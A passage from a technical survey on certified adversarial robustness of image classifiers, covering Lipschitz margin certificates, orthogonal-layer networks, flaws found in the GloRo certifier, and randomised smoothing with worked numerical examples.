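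A million points can densely cover a square but not ImageNet's 150,528-dimensional input space, so Khromov and Singh instead took the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients for a smaller network, ResNet18, and computed gradients at a million random blends of them. The gradient norms rose by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, images altered by an attack raised the largest slope only slightly. Finlay and colleagues found that PGD moved nearly all images into steeper regions. These findings are compatible because the training set already includes images near a boundary, so the slope at an individual image can rise a lot while the maximum over the whole set barely changes.

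All these checks produce further lower bounds, and the blends cover only a tiny part of the input space. Mismatches between layers multiply quickly, so most of the 40 orders of magnitude plausibly come from the looseness of the product bound. But the gap alone does not show where the true constant lies between the two bounds.

ECLipsE's upper bound of 17.88 for the MNIST network proves that the product bound of 26.78 was at least 1.5 times the true constant. In Xu and Sivaranjani's smallest balls, the upper bound nearly met the gradient norm, so the local constant is known almost exactly. The global constant of the same network could still be enormous. Their networks had at most 128 units per layer, far fewer than ResNet50.

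## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

An upper bound on a network's slope limits how much the gaps between its scores can change when the input moves a given distance. If the predicted class leads every other class by more than that limit, no input change within that distance can alter the prediction.

### The margin certificate

Suppose the list of class scores f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, with inputs and scores both measured in the ℓ2 norm. As Brau and colleagues set out, no perturbation smaller than

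margin / (√2 × L)

can then change the prediction. This number is the *certificate* for the input. To prove it, take the predicted class y and any other class j.

1. A perturbation δ changes the scores by a list of amounts Δ, whose length ‖Δ‖ is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a list that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That list has length √2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖.
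3. The lead is at least the margin to begin with. If √2 × L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin, y stays ahead of j. The same holds for every other class, so the prediction stays the same.

For the ℓ∞ norm, 2 replaces √2, because both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ in opposite directions.

The linear classifier has scores g/2 and −g/2, so L is √2 and the certificate at the chosen input is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Dividing g by its slope of 2 also gives 0.5, the true distance to the decision boundary. If we could only prove that the slope is at most 20, the certified radius would be 1/20 = 0.05, which is correct but ten times smaller than it could be. Underestimating the slope as 0.2 would give a radius of 5, which is a false guarantee.

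### The local form

Hein and Andriushchenko had already proved a sharper version in 2017. It guarantees the prediction up to the distance

max over R of min{ R, min over j of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_y − f_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x.

The pairwise version improves on the simple certificate by bounding the difference between two scores directly, so changes that affect both scores equally don't matter. For example, we can add the same function h to both scores of the linear classifier, where h has slope 10 in a direction perpendicular to w. This changes no predictions, but it raises the Lipschitz constant of the scores from √2 to √200, or about 14. The simple certificate then falls to 1/(√2 × √200) = 0.05, even though the Lipschitz constant is exact. The pairwise version still gives 0.5, because h cancels in the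 difference.

The formula also uses only the slopes near the input. Suppose the score difference is 1 at the input, and its slope is 2 within distance 1 of the input and 200 further away. The global constant gives a radius of 1/200 = 0.005, while R = 1 gives 0.5. R = 0.1 would give only 0.1, and R = 2 would give 0.005 again, so the formula uses the R that gives the largest radius.

The denominator, a bound on the largest gradient, is hard to obtain. Local methods, such as those of Shi and colleagues, must prove it separately for every input. With a known global constant, certifying an input takes only the forward pass that computes its scores.

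Hein and Andriushchenko also penalised the gradient differences during training. This penalty improved the robustness of kernel methods and neural networks with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within the certified radius, but the loss can still change a great deal. In the linear example, the loss more than doubles within that radius, from 0.313 to 0.693.

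A confidently wrong prediction can also have a large certificate, so researchers report *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least a stated radius. This share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst perturbations of that size.

A large margin gives a large certified radius only if the Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average rate of nearly 150 per unit of distance. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its margin can fall at a rate of at most √2. A margin of only 0.34 therefore gives it a certified radius of about 0.24.

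ResNet-56's boundary is *at most* 0.07 away from this image, while the other network's certificate proves that its boundary is *at least* 0.24 away. The second network is therefore more than three times as robust at this image, even if its certificate is loose.

### Layers that preserve length

Few ordinary networks get useful certificates, because their proven Lipschitz bounds are too high. The usual solution is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Limiting the network's constant to 1 does not in itself restrict which predictions a classifier can make, since dividing all its scores by L leaves its predictions unchanged.

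Most of these networks use *orthogonal* weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². An orthogonal layer therefore scales all directions equally, which removes the mismatch between layers that makes the product of their norms a loose bound.

The activation function can make the bound loose again. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shrinks some differences between inputs. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use *MaxMin*, which sorts values in pairs. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the vector's length stays the same.

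Such networks may also be unable to represent enough functions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm. A more recent proof covers ReLU networks with *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

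### Three ways to keep a matrix orthogonal

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix W orthogonal by itself. The oldest remedy, used in Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks, is to penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which are all zero when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that, with the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value σ of W into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.9 becomes 0.986 after one step and 0.9997 after two.

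During training, however, there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away, so they are only approximately orthogonal. If each of 100 layers stretches some vectors by 1% too much, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network is 1.01^100, or about 2.7. A certified radius that assumes a constant of 1 could then be about 2.7 times too large.

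*Parameterisation* avoids this by computing W from other numbers that training may change freely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is any matrix with linearly independent columns. To see why W is orthogonal, write P for V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so P is symmetric and P² = P. Therefore WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

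If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5, and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W is a reflection because it turns (1, 2) into (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged. It remains a reflection if gradient descent changes V to any other non-zero column. Representing a rotation by 90 degrees takes two such layers in a row. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula at every frequency after a Fourier transform.

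Earlier parameterisations relied on approximations that can break the guarantee. SOC computes a matrix exponential from finitely many terms of a series, so its layers may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. LOT computes a matrix square root iteratively, and Lai and colleagues found that it could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own formula needs no iteration.

The third way is to optimise directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and leaves this set, so the optimiser follows a curve within it. It computes WᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and keeps only the *skew-symmetric* part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. It then replaces W with W × exp(−αA), where α is the step size. The new W is still orthogonal because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal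 matrices. In two dimensions, each step is a small rotation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method for networks with up to two billion parameters. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so for the smallest steps they use the approximation I + A + A²/2, where A now includes the step size and sign. This stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8 for a rotation by an angle θ. In the range where they use the approximation, each step increases a vector's length by at most about two parts in ten million. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data by resetting all the singular values to 1.

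The method does not work directly on convolutions, because nobody knows of a suitable update for their kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt instead mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and undoes the mixing. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. MaxMin is a special case of this function, up to a rotation before and after.

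### Training for a large margin

A 1-Lipschitz network that gives all classes nearly equal scores has certified radii close to zero, so training must also enlarge the margin. One simple approach is to subtract a fixed amount from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the true class's original score exceeds every other score by more than that amount.

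*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, which adds an extra class meaning "not certified". For a target radius ε, the extra class's score is

max over j ≠ y of (f_j + ε × L_yj),

where y is the predicted class and L_yj is an upper bound on the slope of f_y − f_j. If the extra score is the highest, some rival might overtake y within distance ε, and the network gives no certificate.

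At the usual input, the linear classifier has scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the slope of their difference is 2. For ε = 0.3, the extra class's score is −0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is below 0.5, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 0.6, the extra score is 0.7, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is not certified. Cross-entropy over all three classes is 0.71 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. Training can reduce this loss by widening the gap between the classifier's two scores or by lowering the slope, since GloRo recomputes the bounds from the current weights.

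A later loss, EMMA, adjusts the required lead for each image so that training concentrates on the rivals that are actually close. Lai and colleagues took the opposite problem, the images whose margins are already large enough. Their *logit annealing* loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the true class's probability after subtracting 2 from its score and dividing all the scores by T. With their usual values of T = 0.75 and β = 5, and two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β falls from 0.71 at a margin of zero to 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. Images with large margins therefore hardly affect training. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy to 0.284.

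Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. They support this with a theorem that, if the model class is simple enough, the margin loss on the training set cannot be much lower than the error rate on new data. The theorem is a rearranged standard generalisation bound, and it gives no useful limit when the model's error rate is low. Their measurements are better evidence, since no training image had a margin above 2 even when they rewarded large margins more strongly.

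### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best current methods for ℓ2 certificates. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The results below cover only Lipschitz networks. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network, and AOL is a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

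| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
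| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At the smallest radius, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a level each. Certified accuracy drops quickly as the radius grows, even though these perturbations are small.

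CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are far enough apart to allow a certified radius of 1.37 at every training image, but the best network in the table certifies little more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.424.

Clean accuracy is also lower. Without generated images, the best LipNeXt network has a clean accuracy almost ten percentage points below the 94.78% of the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues attacked. Training on generated images closes most of this gap, but a standard network could train on them too. There is also a trade-off between accuracy at small and large radii. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.424 among the networks trained without generated images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger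 radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

On ImageNet, the cost is much higher.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 0.141 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
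| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LiResNet is an earlier design that penalises the layers' Lipschitz constants. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so even the LipNeXt network trained for the smaller radius is much less accurate. Training for a radius of 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 16 points. That radius is still modest, since a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level.

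Larger networks help. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. Extra depth helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising at about 64 layers. However, improving accuracy through size takes many more parameters. At radius 0.141 on the full dataset, LipNeXt uses more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet with generated images but certifies only 0.5 points more.

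### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bracket the true value only if they are measured on the same network, in the same norm and at the same radius. Lai and colleagues compare them for a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 81.1%, using the AutoAttack set of attacks in the ℓ2 norm.

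| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 0.282 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 0.424 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest radius, more than a fifth of the test images are classified correctly and withstand AutoAttack but are not certified. For each of these images, either AutoAttack missed a perturbation that changes the prediction, or the prediction is robust at this radius and the certificate is too small to prove it. These figures do not show which.

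LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy is not comparable with the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps under attack, because the perturbations differ in size. The attack may change every pixel value by 8/255, which amounts to an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's ℓ2 certificate has a radius of 0.141, which covers uniform changes of only 0.65/255.

Under the same 8/255 limit, the larger BRONet, trained without generated images, keeps only 21.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. By available measurements, Bartoldson and colleagues' network is therefore far more robust in that norm, but it has no proof of robustness. Networks trained specifically for ℓ∞ certificates do have such proofs at this limit. For one of them, SABR, Lai and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.7%. The two figures are nearly equal, but the network classifies only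 52.0% of the clean images correctly.

### Errors in certification programs

The certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but a program calculates L and the margin. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the published GloRo program certify predictions that were not robust.

The first was an error in power iteration, which the program uses to estimate the layers' norms. Each round should end by dividing a vector by its length, but the program first added a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, the billionth was larger than the length, so the vector kept shrinking and the estimated norm came out too low.

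To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without any defence, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last layer. This leaves the network's function the same, but the program's estimate of the Lipschitz constant collapsed, and it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a network as robust, and checking it with the GloRo program would appear to confirm the claim.

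The second error affected ties. When computing the extra class's score, the program should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, no class was left to compare with the predicted one, and the program certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, where no positive radius is safe. Tobler and colleagues could find these inputs by gradient descent for networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

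The third problem came from rounding. With sufficiently tiny weights, the computed Lipschitz constant was zero, so every prediction appeared safe at every distance.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematical proofs about the code itself. It differs from the GloRo program in several ways:

- It uses Gram iteration instead of power iteration, and adds a bound on the error from every truncated number.
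- It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot make a bound too low.
- For each pair of classes, it multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights in the last layer. This gives the pairwise bound L_yj.
- It certifies a prediction only if the lead over every other class is strictly larger than ε × L_yj, which excludes ties.

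The verifier has checked that whenever the program certifies an output, the prediction is robust, given a few standard linear algebra facts that Tobler and colleagues entered as assumptions. Computing the bounds is slow but is needed only once per network. Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Below the GloRo program by | Time to compute bounds |
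|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

The two programs give nearly the same results on these networks, which nobody had manipulated. The GloRo errors therefore matter most when the model or the input comes from someone with a reason to cheat. On CIFAR-10, the main drawback of verification is that it is restricted to simple networks. BRONet certifies 70.6% at the same radius, almost twice as much as the simple networks.

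The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which excludes both BRONet and LipNeXt. It also assumes that the network computes exactly, whereas real networks round at every layer. This rounding could matter more for LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) report that their tests for *Orthogonium*, a library of layers for 1-Lipschitz networks, uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

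## What sampling can prove

Sampling requires only the network's outputs, whereas the certificates in the last section require all its weights. But as CLEVER showed, sampling cannot bound the steepest slope, because the samples can all miss a steep region. Sampling is much better at measuring proportions and averages under a known distribution. It can bound how often random noise causes an error. It can also measure how clearly one class wins a vote among noisy copies of an input, which leads to a certified radius.

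### Failure probabilities

If a perturbation drawn from a chosen noise distribution causes an error with probability p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. If the model classifies all n perturbed inputs correctly, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 draws. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 7/n.

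The limit holds for any network and any number of input dimensions. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. But it applies only to the chosen distribution, so a limit computed with Gaussian noise does not cover fog or rotated images. Ruling out rare failures also takes many draws. Showing that p is below one in a million takes three million draws without an error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, mention a more efficient technique by Webb and colleagues for estimating robustness to noise. They did not use it because it seems to lack formal guarantees.

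### Robustness to most perturbations

Some researchers define robustness by the failure probability. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) call a classifier *probabilistically robust* at an input if a random perturbation causes an error with probability at most ρ. If ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right for at least 99% of perturbations. For other losses, they replace the largest loss with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ.

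Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate of the linear classifier's input. The noise typically has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, and the resulting change in the score g has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The average loss under this noise is 0.317, barely above the 0.313 at the original input. Robey and colleagues' measure with ρ = 0.01 is 0.46, but the largest loss within an ℓ2 distance of 10 is 19.

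When no adversary is present, 0.46 describes the classifier better than 19. A camera's sensor noise, for example, does not depend on the model's weights, so the failure probability determines how often the system errs. Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events, and note that control theory and operations research have long used constraints that only need to hold with high probability. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, probabilistic robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, whereas worst-case robustness does. It also needs no more training data than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount. On CIFAR-10, when they required robustness to 99% of the points in an ℓ∞ ball, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.

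Later papers use related measures that are not interchangeable. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as one minus the failure probability, without a tolerance. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) approximate how much the network's output changes at random points in a ball and take the average. They call the result perturbation stability, but Huang and colleagues use that name for the share of inputs whose prediction does not change. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) treat the network as a black box and estimate an upper limit on its mean squared error that should hold with high probability. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standardised benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

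### A rare failure can be close by

With the same noise, the linear classifier fails only if g falls by more than 1, which is five standard deviations. This happens about three times in ten million draws, so a test with a million draws would most likely produce no failures. Yet the decision boundary is only 0.5 from the input, a twentieth of the noise's typical length, and an attacker can find it by computing one gradient.

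For a flat boundary at distance r and noise with standard deviation σ, the failure probability is Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the boundary were as far away as the noise typically reaches, r would be 10 and the failure probability would be about 10^−2174, which is too small to establish with any feasible number of draws.

The nearest error can be even closer if the boundary is not flat. Suppose a model errs only in a tiny ball centred 0.001 from the input. Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions would almost never land there, so the failure probability would be close to zero.

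Even a failure probability of three in ten million matters if the system makes enough predictions. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with fresh noise of this kind, would produce an error about every 32 hours.

### Randomised smoothing

The failure probability under noise at one input limits the failure probability at nearby inputs, because the noise around them covers almost the same region. *Randomised smoothing* uses this by replacing a single prediction with a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input.

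For any *base classifier*, let p_c(x) be the probability that it outputs class c when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of the input x. The *smoothed classifier* predicts the class with the highest p_c(x).

According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues used this construction to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Their proof used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the vote probabilities can guarantee.

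The shortest derivation of that radius uses a Lipschitz constant. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)), the inverse of Φ applied to the vote probability, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm. Let σ = 1 and let u be any unit vector.

1. The vote probability p is the average of a function h, which is 1 where the base classifier answers c and 0 elsewhere, over Gaussian noise z around x. Moving x shifts the noise and leaves h alone, so p changes smoothly even where h jumps. The slope of p in direction u is the average of h(x + z) × (z·u).
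2. Among all functions h with the same p, this average is largest if h is 1 exactly where z·u is largest. The base classifier is then linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to u. For any other h, taking some of the region where h is 1 and moving it to places with a higher z·u would increase the slope.
3. The variable z·u has a standard normal distribution, so the largest possible slope of p is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density.
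4. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore at most 1. For other values of σ, rescaling the input gives 1/σ.

Neither the base classifier's slope nor the number of dimensions appears in the result. The result applies even if the base classifier is the function with a million stripes or a network behind Goodfellow's staircase.

The vote probability also has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant is much less useful. Salman and colleagues' bound on it, about 0.8/σ, cannot certify a radius above 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so it imposes no such ceiling.

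### From the vote to a radius

The rest of the proof works like the margin certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p_c) in place of the class scores. Let A be the winning class and B the runner-up. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. A therefore stays ahead for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Most programs use the simpler formula R ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which holds because the other classes share at most 1 − p_A of the votes. It is exact with two classes but can give a much smaller radius than the full formula with more. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.19 and the simpler one 0.06. The full formula is harder to use because it also requires estimating the runner-up's probability from samples. The standard correction divides the allowed error among all classes (1,000 for ImageNet). *Bridging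 the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes to between three and five, which gives less conservative radii without extra samples.

For the linear classifier with σ = 0.25, the noise gives g a standard deviation of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The score of 1 is two standard deviations above zero, so the first class wins a vote with probability Φ(2) = 0.977. The radius is σ times that number of standard deviations, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Any other σ gives the same radius. Doubling σ, for example, makes the vote less clear by halving the number of standard deviations, so the product is still 0.5.

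The certificate is exact for linear classifiers because they are the worst case in the proof. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a linear base classifier with the same vote probabilities at the input whose winning class loses the vote after the perturbation. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the base classifier.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In this example, it has a typical length of 25, fifty times the certified radius.

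### Counting the votes

For a neural network, no formula gives p_A, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. *Choose the class.* Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most frequent answer.
2. *Count votes.* Draw n fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to that class. The fresh sample matters because the class won the first vote partly by luck.
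3. *Take a lower confidence limit.* Find the smallest p_A for which a count at least this high would still have a probability of α, usually 0.001. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write it as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k is the number of votes.
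4. *Convert or abstain.* If the limit is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, return no answer.

Given 1,000 noisy copies, the linear classifier would typically assign 977 to the first class. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on the probability of that class is 0.958, so the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.958) = 0.433 instead of 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the first class | Lower limit | Certified radius | Radius after a unanimous vote |
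|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 977 | 0.958 | 0.433 | 0.616 |
| 10,000 | 9,772 | 0.972 | 0.479 | 0.800 |
| 100,000 | 97,725 | 0.976 | 0.493 | 0.953 |

The last column gives the largest certificate possible for any input and any base classifier at σ = 0.25. After a unanimous vote, the lower limit is α^(1/n), which is the same calculation as the 3/n rule with a different confidence level. The largest possible certificate grows slowly with the number of copies, from 2.5σ for 1,000 to 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Even a base classifier that always gives the same answer gets no larger certificate, although no perturbation can change its predictions.

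### What the 99.9% refers to

The confidence level applies to the random draws in the vote count, not to the perturbations. If the lower limit is correct, the smoothed prediction stays the same under *every* perturbation shorter than the radius, including one chosen by an attacker. If the draws were unlucky, the limit may be too high and the radius too large. Probabilistic robustness, by contrast, allows some perturbations to cause errors even when the estimate is perfect.

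With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average, and the user cannot tell from the output which ones are false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the figure *approximate* certified accuracy, though they found that the correction for these errors is negligible when α is small. A user who repeats the procedure on an image and keeps the largest radius no longer has 99.9% confidence in that radius.

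### The original classifier has no certificate

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. If the base classifier misclassifies the points in a tiny ball 0.001 from the input, very few noisy copies of the input land there. The vote stays nearly unanimous and the certified radius stays large, even though those points are adversarial examples for the base classifier. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee to someone who deploys the base classifier alone for speed.

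The user must therefore hold a vote for every prediction, which takes fewer copies than certification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote among 100 copies, with an accuracy of 65%. Their prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The system then often gives no answer, even though the certificate is correct.

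The theorem allows any base classifier, but most ordinary networks get poor certificates because they were not trained on such noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with added Gaussian noise, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. *Denoised smoothing* instead puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. The two networks together act as the base classifier, so the proof still applies. Recent systems use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as the denoiser.

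Choosing σ involves a trade-off. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured it for one denoised classifier on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 copies per image.

| σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

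The zeros in the first row come from the ceiling of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25. This σ and this number of copies cannot certify a radius of 1.0, so the zeros do not show that the classifier is fragile at that radius.

### The cost of certification

To certify each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with one graphics card. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days, so the team certified only 500. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per input for standard smoothing on a newer card. They used a tenth as many copies but also had to run a diffusion model for each one. Brau and colleagues stress that a Lipschitz network certifies an input with a single forward pass.

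Some methods save part of this computation, for example by drawing fewer copies for easy images, but *RRISE* (2026) notes that they mostly reduce the sampling and do not replace it. Lin and colleagues approximate the network's features by a linear function around the input, work out the approximate distribution of the scores under noise, and sample from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. They report that this is nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times faster on small devices.

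Lin and colleagues argue that the formal guarantee still holds. However, their confidence limit accounts only for the randomness of sampling from the approximate distribution, so the certificate also depends on how good the approximation is. The linear approximation is meant for small perturbations, but smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194 on a standard ImageNet input, far larger than any radius in use.

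### Perturbations of every pixel

Gaussian smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, which become weak for ℓ∞ perturbations in high dimension. A change of up to ε in each of d coordinates can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Cohen and colleagues' result on longer perturbations means that the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius.

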